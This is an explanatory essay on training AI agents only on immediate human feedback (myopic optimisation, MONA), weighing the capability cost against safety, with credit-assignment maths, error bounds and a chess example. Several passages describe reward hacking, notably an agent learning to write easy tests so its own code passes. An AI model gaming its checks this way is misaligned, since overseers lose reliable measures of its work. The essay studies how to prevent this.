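# What Training Only on Immediate Human Feedback Costs in Capability

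## What does it mean to train only on immediate human feedback?

Training an AI system only on immediate human feedback means that a person judges each action when the system takes it, and that judgement alone makes the action more or less likely in future. If the rater likes a system's plan for a piece of research, training reinforces proposals of that kind, even if the research comes to nothing six months later. The usual alternative for long tasks is to wait for the result and use it to reinforce or discourage all the actions that led to it.

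Some AI safety researchers are interested in training only on immediate human feedback because it removes a reason for a system to learn plans that mislead its raters. But it may also keep the system from learning what works over many steps. How much capability is lost depends on the task, how far ahead the raters can see, and some easily confused details of the training.

Both kinds of training belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes at each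 temperature. The policy starts close to random, and over many attempts training shifts it towards actions that brought reward. In a language model, the policy is the neural network and the actions are pieces of text. A step is one action and the rating or response from the world that follows it.

A single reward is poor evidence that an action was wise. Put the room at 60°F and suppose that the heater adds one degree per step. Turning it on earns nothing for seven steps, and the first reward arrives on the eighth. So reinforcement learning normally aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from a step to the end of the task, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

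$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, that first reward is worth $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, when the heater goes on, which is enough to favour heating. At 0 it is worth nothing, so on and off both score zero at 60°F and training has no basis for choosing between them. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls an agent with a discount factor of 0 "myopic". Myopic training adjusts each step using only that step's own reward.

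The action value, written $Q$, is the expected return after taking a given action and then following a given policy. The state value is the expected return from a situation before the policy has picked an action. The advantage is the action value minus the state value. If a situation is worth 5 on average and an action leads to an expected 6, that action has an advantage of +1, and training makes it more likely. Reward and value can differ. In a small grid world in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent that moves at random collects 10 points on leaving one special square, but the square's value is only 8.8, because the agent lands near an edge where it tends to incur penalties. Another square gives 5 points and has a value of 5.3. Credit assignment means working out which earlier steps helped or hurt later rewards, and myopic training does none of it across steps.

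### Who rewards, when, and how far back

Systems that learn from human feedback can differ independently in who supplies the reward, when it arrives, and how far back it counts. The last of these is the training horizon, the number of steps a reward can influence.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the reward | When | How far back it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training on single replies | People who compare replies, usually through a model that imitates their choices | After the reply, before the conversation goes on | That reply only |
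| Step ratings, summed over the task | People, or a model that grades steps | At each step | That step and every earlier one |
| Fully myopic training on step ratings | People, or a model of their judgement | At each step, before its consequences are known | That step only |
| Outcome reward | A test, a game result, or a person who judges the finished work | At the end | Every step of the task |

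Suppose an agent has three steps to fix a bug. It can start by patching the line that looks wrong or by writing a test that reproduces the bug. A rater who scores each step as it happens gives the patch 0.8 and the test 0.5, so training only on immediate feedback favors the patch. But the next two steps score 0.3 and 0.2 after the patch, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 after the test, and the bug gets fixed only if the agent starts with the test.

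Fully myopic training favours the patch, which is rated 0.8 against 0.5 for the test. Preference training would do the same, since a rater shown the two openings side by side would pick the patch. Training on summed ratings favours the test, which totals 2.1 against 1.3 for the patch. An outcome reward of 1 for a fixed bug and 0 for a broken one also favours the test. With discounted sums, the two openings tie when $\gamma$ is 3/7, or about 0.43. Training favours the patch below that value and the test above it.

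The rater in this example gave the same scores at the same moments under both the myopic and the summed arrangement, so rating each step does not by itself make training myopic. If the training algorithm adds the ratings up, the rating of step three reinforces step one, just as a final result would. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic training on ratings that include a forecast of an action's later usefulness. They make the same point about "process supervision", the practice of rewarding intermediate steps. They argue that when ordinary reinforcement learning passes those rewards back to earlier steps, the system learns to follow a process that looks good and also achieves a high reward at the end.

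The term "process supervision" has been used in two senses. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, a 2025 interview, Daniel Filan asked Lindner, who co-wrote *MONA*, how the method differed from process supervision. Lindner replied that some people had once used the term for exactly the myopic version, but that it now typically means rewarding individual steps while still optimising their sum. The grader is also often another model rather than a person. A process reward model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, estimates whether an intermediate step is useful or correct. Training on the sum of its scores can reinforce unwanted steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a language model that learned from summed step scores to produce more "thinking" steps and fewer attempts at a solution, because the thinking steps scored much higher.

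Later events can also affect training through the rater. Suppose the algorithm is fully myopic, but the rater waits until the task is over before scoring any step. After watching the patch fail, the rater gives it 0.2 and gives the test 0.9. Each score still counts for one step only, but training now favours the test because the rater knew the outcome when scoring the first step. This arrangement is called semi-myopia. It may be a sensible compromise, but it is not immediate feedback. Farquhar and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the rater watches everything that happens, observes the final reward and does the same calculation as reinforcement learning would. Training is then equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and loses whatever protection myopia offered.

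Training only on immediate feedback constrains both the rater and the algorithm. The rater must score each step before seeing its results, and the algorithm must apply that score to that step alone. The rater can still guess at the results and give a quick patch a lower score because it seems likely to cause trouble. The part of the score based on that guess is rater foresight.

Outcome reward is close to standard textbook advice. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, since a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. With language models, software often judges the outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers replace the model of human preferences with a verifier, which might check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, and leave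 the optimisation stage unchanged. But a person can also judge finished work, as when a client rejects a completed website, so human feedback can itself be an outcome reward.

### Why ordinary preference training is nearly myopic

Chat models owe much of their manner to preference training. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then supplies the scores on which the chat model trains. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that each reply has a hidden score $R$ and that the chance of a person preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

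$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

A lead of one point therefore means that people pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

Theorists commonly study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the form described in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The model responds, receives a preference as feedback, and the episode ends. This is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. The player sees a situation, pulls one lever and gets one payout, and the pull has no effect on which situation comes next.

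The discount factor doesn't matter in a bandit problem, where actions influence only the immediate reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that a myopic agent loses nothing under this condition. Standard preference training meets the condition by design because, as Lambert explains, the model's reply does not define the next prompt. In a real conversation, the reply does affect what the user writes next. A clarifying question may save ten minutes of misunderstanding, but this kind of training never simulates the user's next message. The way trainers posed the problem makes the chat model short-sighted, without anyone having to choose a myopic algorithm.

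The horizon is still one reply even though implementations usually set $\gamma$ to 1, which may give the opposite impression. In the code, $\gamma$ applies between tokens, the word fragments that make up a reply. One score covers the whole reply, and Lambert explains that a factor of 1 helps the algorithm treat every token as part of the same action.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to models trained on reasoning problems. Each token only extends the text so far, so generating a complete answer amounts to one very large action with one reward at the end. On that view, a model rewarded for a correct proof is also making a one-step choice, even if the proof runs to pages and the reward reinforces every line. Whether a training method is myopic therefore depends on how big a step is. For a conversational assistant, the natural step is a turn, meaning one reply, so preference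 training on single replies is immediate feedback or very near it.

Lindner similarly told Filan that the way developers currently do RLHF is "kind of MONA already", because they typically optimise for a single response. He considers agents that act in an environment the interesting cases. Trainers might let such an agent work for an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and evaluating the final result.

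The "kind of" matters because trainers can also model a conversation of several turns as a task with a longer horizon, which the bandit description doesn't fit. Preference training is also only one stage of a modern recipe. The recipes Lambert describes add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that stage uses a growing share of the computing power in recent recipes for coding agents. Few leading models are now trained only on immediate feedback, so measuring how much capability is lost by training that way requires choosing comparisons carefully.

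### Why accept a cost, and what counts as one

The reason to accept a less capable agent is that if it gains nothing from later ratings, training gives it no incentive to make those ratings wrong. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and the program is scored by the share of those tests it passes. If that score also counts for the test-writing step, training favours tests so easy that almost anything passes. If it doesn't, easy tests bring no extra reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive at each action to control all the later states and rewards of the task. Under their myopic scheme, the incentive covers only the state and ratings that belong to the current action. The agent can still learn to impress the rater within a single step, for instance by flattery. It may also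 have picked up bad habits elsewhere, so removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

The reward measured in training is a poor measure of how much capability an agent loses when it is trained myopically. Such an agent will collect less of that reward than one trained on full returns almost by definition, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because only the second is trained to maximize the total. In their version of the test-writing task, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more measured reward but wrote worse programs, judged by separate tests it had no part in writing, so its extra reward should not be counted as capability.

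Capability cost here means lower performance on the task as people truly intended it, compared with training the same model on outcomes. If $J$ stands for that intended performance, the cost is

$$J(\text{outcome-trained}) - J(\text{trained on immediate feedback})$$

It can be large, it can be zero, and where the outcome reward is easy to cheat it can be negative.

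## What does a system fail to learn when later results cannot change its reward?

A myopically trained agent can't learn that an early step was good if nobody thought so at the time, because the final score doesn't affect the reward for that step. An agent trained on outcomes can learn this from the final score.

Suppose a coding assistant again chooses between patching a bug and first writing a failing test that reproduces it. The rater still scores the patch at 0.8 and the test at 0.5. Starting with the patch, which treats only the symptom, leads to a working program 40% of the time, while starting with the test does so 90% of the time (both rates are invented for illustration). Before training, the assistant starts each way half the time, so it succeeds in 65% of its attempts.

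### How a final score reaches an early step

The simplest method is to average. Suppose the assistant makes twenty attempts, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Ten open with the patch, and four of those succeed. Ten open with the test, and nine succeed. The average score is 0.4 after a patch, 0.9 after a test and 0.65 overall, so the test has an advantage of +0.25 and the patch −0.25. Nobody has to know why the test helped. Training then changes the policy $\pi$ in this direction:

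$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, and $A$ is the action's advantage. The test therefore becomes more likely and the patch less likely.

The algorithm doesn't need to sort attempts by how they began. REINFORCE, the simplest method of this family, credits every action in an attempt with that attempt's whole return, as Zhang explains in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models. This reinforces a lucky patch and punishes one test in ten. Over many attempts these errors average out, because the test appears in more of the successes.

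Restarting a task from the middle gives a more precise estimate of a step's value. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) fed half-finished solutions to mathematics problems back to the model, sampled several new endings for each and counted how many were right. A step's advantage is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. Most steps had little or no advantage, but in one solution a single step turned a doubtful attempt into one that always succeeded. If agents' tasks are similar, a rater could misjudge most steps harmlessly, but misjudging a few could do a lot of harm.

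Restarts take a lot of computation, so a common algorithm called PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from any point in the task. A good critic would predict 0.65 at the start of the bug fix and 0.9 once the test exists. The estimated advantage of a step is

$$A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With no reward yet and $\gamma = 1$, the credit for the test is 0 + 0.9 − 0.65 = +0.25, assigned before anyone knows whether the bug will go away. If the assistant then ruins the repair, the prediction drops and the step that ruined it gets negative credit. The critic learned its 0.9 from how earlier attempts ended, so this credit depends on later results even though it can look like immediate feedback.

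Real critics are much worse than this. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their critic barely beat chance at ranking alternative steps. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that critics' predictions stay nearly flat while the true chance of success jumps between steps. This is partly because the critic trains on the same final score at every point of a response, so any variation in its predictions within the response adds to its measured error. When they trained the critic at only three well-spaced points per response, its error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at three stages of the response. Comparing myopic training with perfect credit assignment would therefore exaggerate how much capability myopic training loses, since outcome training also assigns credit imperfectly.

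Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic altogether. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task (64 per question in the original work), and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Every token in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage. In the bug example, the mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success gets +0.73 and each failure −1.36. The test, with nine successes and one failure, averages about +0.52, while the patch, with four successes and six failures, averages about −0.52. Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, when several attempts share the same opening text, GRPO's update is the same as if that opening had been scored with the average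 result of those attempts.

That only helps if the group contains enough attempts to compare. GRPO is also crude within a single attempt, where it can reinforce mistakes if the attempt succeeds and penalise useful progress if it fails, as Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. In one set-up Zhang mentions, agents fixing software took about 64 turns per task, and a single final score is a noisy guide to that many decisions.

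GRPO doesn't have to be far-sighted either. A trainer could make it myopic by comparing only the ratings of the opening step. *DeepSeekMath* also has a version of GRPO that uses step ratings, but it isn't myopic because it sums them over later steps.

### What the coding assistant learns

In the bug example, the result depends on the reward the algorithm gets for each of the two openings. In the last two rows of this table, the reward combines the rater's first impression with a forecast of eventual success, as in Farquhar and colleagues' MONA.

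| Training | Signal for the patch | Signal for the test | Opening it learns | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, first impressions only | 0.8 | 0.5 | Patch | 40% |
| Outcome reward | 0.4 | 0.9 | Test | 90% |
| Myopic, plus an accurate forecast | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | Test | 90% |
| Myopic, plus a cautious forecast | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 | Patch | 40% |

Myopic training on first impressions lowers the assistant's success rate below the 65% it had before training. The capability cost, as defined earlier, is 50 percentage points. An accurate forecast eliminates this cost, even though the algorithm is still myopic and never receives any results.

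The cautious rater knows that the test is the better opening but estimates the gap in success at 25 points when it is really 50. The first impression favours the patch by 0.3, which outweighs the estimated gap, so the system learns to open with the patch. If the rater scored only the forecast, ranking the two openings correctly would be enough for the system to learn the test.

Critics of myopic training have used the example of an agent that sends an email. If the agent is trained on outcomes, the email gets a reward of 0 at first, the reply gets a high or low reward when it arrives, and credit assignment carries that reward back to the email. The person giving rewards only has to recognise a good reply. With immediate feedback, the rater has to judge the email before there is a reply, which means predicting how this recipient will take it. The recipient might ignore long, polite messages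 and answer blunt ones within the hour. An agent trained on outcomes can learn this from a few dozen emails, but a rater giving immediate feedback can teach it only if they already know it.

### Misjudged steps, set-up steps and unimagined strategies

In both the patch and the email examples, the rater misjudges what a step is worth. Outcomes would correct the mistake, but so would a better rating, perhaps from a more experienced programmer or from someone who knows the recipient. The algorithm uses a rating the same way whatever its source, so avoiding this loss doesn't strictly require outcome information.

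Still, good ratings of this kind are hard to get. Zhang argues that the decisive steps in agents' tasks are rare and often recognisable only in retrospect. Jung and colleagues tested how well AI judges could spot such steps in retrospect. They asked each judge to compare a successful attempt with failed ones and pick the few turns it thought had made the difference. Then they restarted the task eight times from just before each pick and eight times from just after it, to see whether the success rate had gone up. On a task that involved searching for answers to questions, it had gone up for 58.5% to 72.4% of the picks, depending on the judge, compared with 19.5% of random picks. Eight restarts is a small sample, so some good picks will have failed the check by chance. But unlike an immediate rater, these judges knew how every attempt had ended.

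Checking the judge's picks against results also produced better agents. Jung and colleagues compared their method, which does this check, with one that turned the same AI model's verdicts on each action directly into credit. Both methods also used final outcomes. Across three kinds of task, Jung's method averaged 59.4% versus 54.3% with a smaller model, and 64.4% versus 62.3% with a larger one.

Set-up steps are harder to rate because their value depends on what the system does next. The 90% success rate after writing a failing test assumes that the assistant then uses the test. Suppose the rate is only 30% when it ignores the test. An assistant that uses its tests one time in ten would then succeed in 36% of the attempts that start with a test, which is worse than patching. Outcome training would push it towards patching unless it learned to use its tests more than one time in six. A rater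 who understands the whole plan can do better by rewarding the assistant first for writing a test that makes later steps possible, and then for using it. Learning to combine steps therefore depends on good ratings rather than outcome information, which may not be enough on its own to find these combinations.

To rate a step, the rater has to make an assumption about who will finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues say the rater can either ask whether the step would help if the rater had to finish the task, or predict how useful it will be if the agent continues. They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have produced or carried out.

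Steps that gather information are set-up steps too. *GEM* (2025) describes a game in which a model guesses a number from 1 to 50 and is told after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. Every opening guess has a 2% chance of being right, so if the only reward is for naming the number, myopic training does not favor opening with 25 over opening with 1, although 25 rules out about half the possibilities. Smaller discount factors led a small model in the experiment towards the efficient strategy of halving the range, because they made slow wins worth less. However, a discount factor of 0 would have removed the incentive to halve the range.

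Even a moderate discount on later rewards can hurt performance on longer tasks. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward forty steps away counts for about 13% of its value. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out errands across several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others. They rewarded each turn for the acceptance checks it newly passed. Looking up the list of alarms passes no check, so it gets credit only if the rewards for the changes that follow count too. Discounting those later rewards made attempts shorter and caused agents to fail more of the hard tasks. Counting them in full worked better at all three model sizes.

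Myopic training is partly meant to prevent a system from learning combinations of steps. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high return. A good plan can have the same structure. A myopic algorithm cannot tell the two apart, so it learns only the combinations the rater approves of.

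A system trained only on immediate feedback is unlikely to learn strategies that no rater would have thought of. The standard example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder at the time and understood only after the game that it was brilliant, so an immediate rater would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a move like this would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

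Some new ideas, unlike Move 37, are easy to recognize as good. A programmer may see that a shortcut works as soon as the assistant proposes it, even if the programmer had never thought of it. If the assistant happens to try it, a good rating is enough to reinforce it. Training needs outcome information only for strategies that still look wrong or pointless to the best available rater after that rater has seen them and heard the case for them. How much capability a system loses without this information depends on how many such strategies there are. Go has at least a few, and its final score is perfectly reliable. In work where the final score is easy to game, a strategy that scores well but makes no sense to experts might be a real discovery or just a way of exploiting the score.

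### A myopically trained model can still plan

A system trained myopically may still think ahead. A language model is trained on many accounts of people debugging programs before anyone rates its first reply, so it may start by writing a failing test simply because good programmers do. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the way a model trained to predict one token at a time can still write a coherent paragraph. The ratings can also encourage planning, because if a rater rewards steps according to where they seem likely to lead, a model that works out where they lead will score better than one that doesn't.

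Myopic training cannot use results to correct those plans. Suppose the assistant arrives from pretraining with a habit of opening with the test 80% of the time, which gives it a success rate of 80%. If the rater likes both openings equally, myopic training doesn't change the habit, and the assistant stays fairly capable. If the rater prefers the patch, training gradually removes the habit. In both cases, the failed patches don't lower the reward for patching.

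The worst case is when the model and the rater share a mistake. Suppose both believe that restarting a server cures a certain fault, when the fault actually comes back overnight. The model plans a restart, the rater approves, and training makes the model more likely to plan a restart next time. A score taken the following morning would make a restart less likely, but myopic training never applies that score to the decision to restart.

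## Would anything be lost if raters could see far enough ahead?

Nothing would be lost if raters knew the true long-run value of every action, because a system trained only on their immediate ratings could then learn the best possible policy. Real raters make mistakes, and the loss depends on how often those mistakes change which action looks best.

MONA, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in January 2025, makes this easy to state. In each situation $s$, the agent should choose the action $a$ that maximises

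$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the rater's estimate of how the action will affect the rest of the task. In practice a rater may give a single number that combines the two. Below, a task has $H$ steps, and its score is the undiscounted sum of the immediate rewards.

### Perfect foresight makes myopic training optimal

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy could get from situation $s$. Ideal foresight means that the approval for an action equals the expected $V^*$ of the situation $s'$ it leads to. The agent then maximises

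$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] = Q^*(s,a)$$

which is the return from taking action $a$ now and playing perfectly afterwards.

We can show that this gives an optimal policy by working backward from the end of the task. At the last step nothing follows, so the action with the highest immediate reward is best. At the step before, the agent will act optimally afterward, so $V^*$ correctly gives the value of what follows, and the action with the highest $Q^*$ is best. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

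So myopic training could in principle have taught AlphaGo to play Move 37 if a rater had recognised the move's value immediately. But a rater who knows $V^*$ has already more or less solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues call their theorem an "existence proof", and it doesn't show where such a rater would come from.

### A rater who knows only the worth of their own play

A weaker assumption is that raters know how well they themselves would do from any situation. Let $\pi$ be the rater's policy and $V_\pi$ its exact value, and let the approval be the expected $V_\pi$ of the next situation. The agent then picks the action with the highest $Q_\pi$, which is the best action if the rater were to finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy, $\pi'$, does at least as well as the rater.

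Imagine that the agent takes the first action and the rater does the rest. This can't be worse than the rater doing everything, because the agent chose the action with the highest value given that the rater would take over:

$$V_\pi(s_1) = Q_\pi(s_1, \pi(s_1)) \le Q_\pi(s_1, \pi'(s_1))$$

If the agent also takes the second action, the same argument shows that the expected score is at least as high as when it hands over after one. The handover can be delayed one step at a time until the agent takes all $H$ actions, and the expected score never drops. An agent that imitated the rater perfectly would only match the rater's score.

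But the agent chooses every action as if the rater were about to take over. Suppose the coding assistant's rater uses tests only one time in ten. With the same invented success rates as before, the chance of success is 36% if the assistant writes a test and this rater takes over, and 40% if it writes the patch, so the assistant learns to start with the patch. It also learns to use a test if one already exists, since that raises the chance of success from 30% to 90%. The trained assistant would therefore succeed 90% of the time if it wrote a test, but it never writes one, so it succeeds only 40% of the time.

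A second round of training would fix this. If the rater now assumed that the assistant would finish the task, the test would be worth 90%, more than the patch. This is policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In a task of $H$ steps, $H$ exact rounds are always enough, because each round makes at least one more step optimal, starting from the last.

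But the second round requires the rater to know how well the new assistant works with tests, and the assistant has just learned not to write any. So the rater has to imagine the performance of a policy they have barely seen at work. Watching the assistant finish some tasks would make the ratings depend on outcomes again, and Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step cheating return when they based approval on playing tasks out.

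Imitation learning, in which a system learns from an expert, has the same limit. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) point out in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* that earlier algorithms with access to an expert's values could guarantee only the expert's performance or a "one-step deviation improvement" over it. That improvement can still be large. The limit applies to what the rater's knowledge guarantees, and some tasks need only one round.

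### How small errors add up

Suppose that every action value the rater supplies is wrong by at most $e$, in either direction. The agent will pass over the best action for another only if the other looks at least as good. At worst, the rater marked the best action down by $e$ and the other one up by $e$, so the mistake costs at most $2e$. Over $H$ steps,

$$V^*(s_1) - V_{\text{agent}}(s_1) \le 2eH$$

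The losses add because each is measured as if the agent played perfectly afterwards, and any later mistake is counted at its own step. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) proves the discounted version, in which the total loss is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the number of steps, so a discount factor of 0.98 corresponds to 50 steps. Mastin and Jaillet note that other researchers have found similar bounds for finite tasks without discounting.

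On a 50-step task scored from 0 to 1, a rater error of 0.01 gives a bound on the lost score of $2 \times 0.01 \times 50 = 1$, which is the entire score. An agent can lose this much. Suppose the right action earns 0.02 at every step and the wrong one earns nothing, so that a perfect agent scores 1. At the start, the right action is worth 1.00 and the wrong one 0.98. A rater who scores the right action 0.01 too low and the wrong one 0.01 too high gives both 0.99. If this happens at every step and the agent always breaks the tie the wrong way, it finishes with 0. To guarantee a score of at least 0.9, the rater's error would have to be no more than 0.001.

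This worst case requires the errors to point the wrong way every time. An agent that broke those ties at random would score about 0.5. Much larger errors can do no harm. A rater who halves every value would give the two opening actions 0.50 and 0.49. The bound guarantees nothing for an error of half the total score, yet the agent learns the perfect policy because the right action still gets the highest rating.

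*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) contains a related theorem that adding the same constant to the forecast for every situation changes nothing. The paper interprets this to mean that only the relative ordering of situations matters, which is a little too strong. The cautious rater from the bug example put the two forecasts in the right order, and the assistant still learned the patch. The forecasts have to keep the totals, $r^I + r^A$, in the right order.

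Rating errors can't change which action is rated best if each is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. So a rater can do damage mainly through a consistent bias on many close calls, as in the 50-step task, or a big misjudgement at one decisive step, as in the bug example. A rater's average accuracy doesn't show whether they are likely to make either kind of error.

### How far ahead an imperfect rater has to look

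If forecasts are unreliable, trainers can let real rewards count for a few steps and use the forecast only for what comes after. Sun and colleagues worked out how much this helps. With a perfect forecast, looking one step ahead is enough. With a forecast that is off by $\epsilon$, they constructed a task in which a one-step agent loses about $\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the error swaps the order of two actions. If real rewards count for $k$ steps, the loss is at most about

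$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\epsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, going from one step to ten cuts the multiplier on the error from 49 to about 4.5. Both formulas leave out constant factors, and the $k$-step one assumes that a single policy can be the best over the next $k$ steps from every situation.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar extension of MONA, in which the agent is trained on rewards from the next $M$ steps plus the rater's approval of the state it has reached by then. This weakens the protection somewhat, since within those steps the agent again gains from setting up later rewards. But a purely one-step agent may learn too little if the approval is poor. In a small pilot, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with approval learned from data, and the agent did the intended task at most 11.9% of the time instead of 99.9%. Very short training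 probably explains part of the drop.

Cheng and colleagues studied a smoother compromise. They take a forecast $h$ of each situation's value and a mixing coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and train the agent on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning. At $\lambda = 0$ it is myopic training with $h$ as the approval. The paper proves that the agent's shortfall from the optimum is the sum of a bias, due to mistakes in the forecast, and a regret, due to the agent not having fully learned the task it was set. Lowering $\lambda$ can increase the bias, but it makes the task easier to learn from limited experience. So a shorter horizon can improve capability when experience is scarce and the forecast is good. On a simulated hopping robot, the best $\lambda$ was about 0.95,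 and raising it above 0.98 made performance worse. By the $1/(1-\tilde\gamma)$ measure, that is a horizon of somewhat less than 20 steps, which is much shorter than usual but still much longer than one step.

Cheng and colleagues also give an example of what makes a forecast useful. An agent starts near the left end of a row of ten cells. Going left earns a small reward almost immediately, while going right brings a penalty first and a reward only later. The best policy is always to go right. When they used the values of a short-sighted policy as the forecast, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent failed to learn to go right. When they used the values of a policy that moves at random, the agent learned the best policy. Random movement scores worse than the short-sighted policy from the starting cell, but its values rise and fall along the row much as the optimal ones do. Someone who performs a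 task badly may therefore still be a good rater of it, and someone competent but short-sighted may be a bad one.

Overrating a situation is also more dangerous than underrating it, because the agent heads for whatever looks good. Cheng and colleagues show that with a suitably pessimistic forecast, the bias depends only on how much the forecast underrates situations along the best path. The cautious rater in the bug example overrated the patch and underrated the test. Correcting only the overestimate would make the totals 1.2 for the patch and 1.25 for the test, so the assistant would learn the test.

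How much lookahead do actual tasks need? Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured this in 155 deterministic environments taken from Atari games, other video games and grid worlds. They analysed a very simple algorithm. From the current situation it tries every sequence of $k$ actions, finishes each one $m$ times with random moves, and takes the first action of the sequence with the best average score. If there are $A$ possible actions per step, the effort grows with $A^k m$, and the effective horizon is the exponent at the cheapest setting:

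$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

where $m_k$ is the number of random finishes needed for at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

In 104 of the 155 environments, one step of lookahead on the exact values of random play was optimal. This is a single round of improvement starting from a rater who knows nothing about how to play, so the ceiling on MONA can be very high, at least in games. Delayed reward alone was not an obstacle either. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon is short, and it stays short when all the points arrive at the end, because episodes finished with random actions still collect them.

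The hard case is a task where only one exact sequence succeeds. With four possible actions and ten steps, the right opening followed by random moves succeeds once in 262,144 attempts, and every other opening always fails. One step of lookahead still ranks the openings correctly, but no human rater could perceive such a small difference. A rater who assumed competent play afterwards would see it easily, since the right opening would then be worth 1 and the others 0. Laidlaw and colleagues could work with gaps that a person would miss because they computed their values by enumerating up to tens of millions of states per game.

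Lengthening the training horizon can make a system with short-sighted raters do worse. Farquhar and colleagues give an example with three steps and one real choice, between an upper and a lower path. An agent that counts one step of reward takes the upper path and gets a total of 91. An agent that counts two steps takes the lower path and gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower one would produce this. The one-step agent does better only by luck, because the path with the higher first reward happens to have the higher total. Counting all three steps would guarantee the right choice, and so would counting two and adding an accurate forecast of the third, but extending the horizon partway without a forecast would not.

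### A chess network that plays without search

Chess can test how well a player can do with a rater's foresight when the player itself never looks beyond the current move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion action values. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these values. The network plays whichever legal move it scores highest, without trying out any continuations. Although it wasn't trained by reinforcement learning, it chooses moves by the same rule as MONA, with the chess engine as the rater and no immediate reward.

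It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so memorisation can't explain this rating. Against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the engine that supplied its training values. Under the usual rating formula, that gap means the engine would take over 90% of the points in a match between them.

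Some of the network's failures happened because it gave several moves the same rating. Ruoss and colleagues sorted the chances of winning into 128 bands, so in a winning position several moves often fell in the top band. A move that forced checkmate in three and another that forced it in five were rated equally, and the network sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game and occasionally failed to win. They fixed this by having Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

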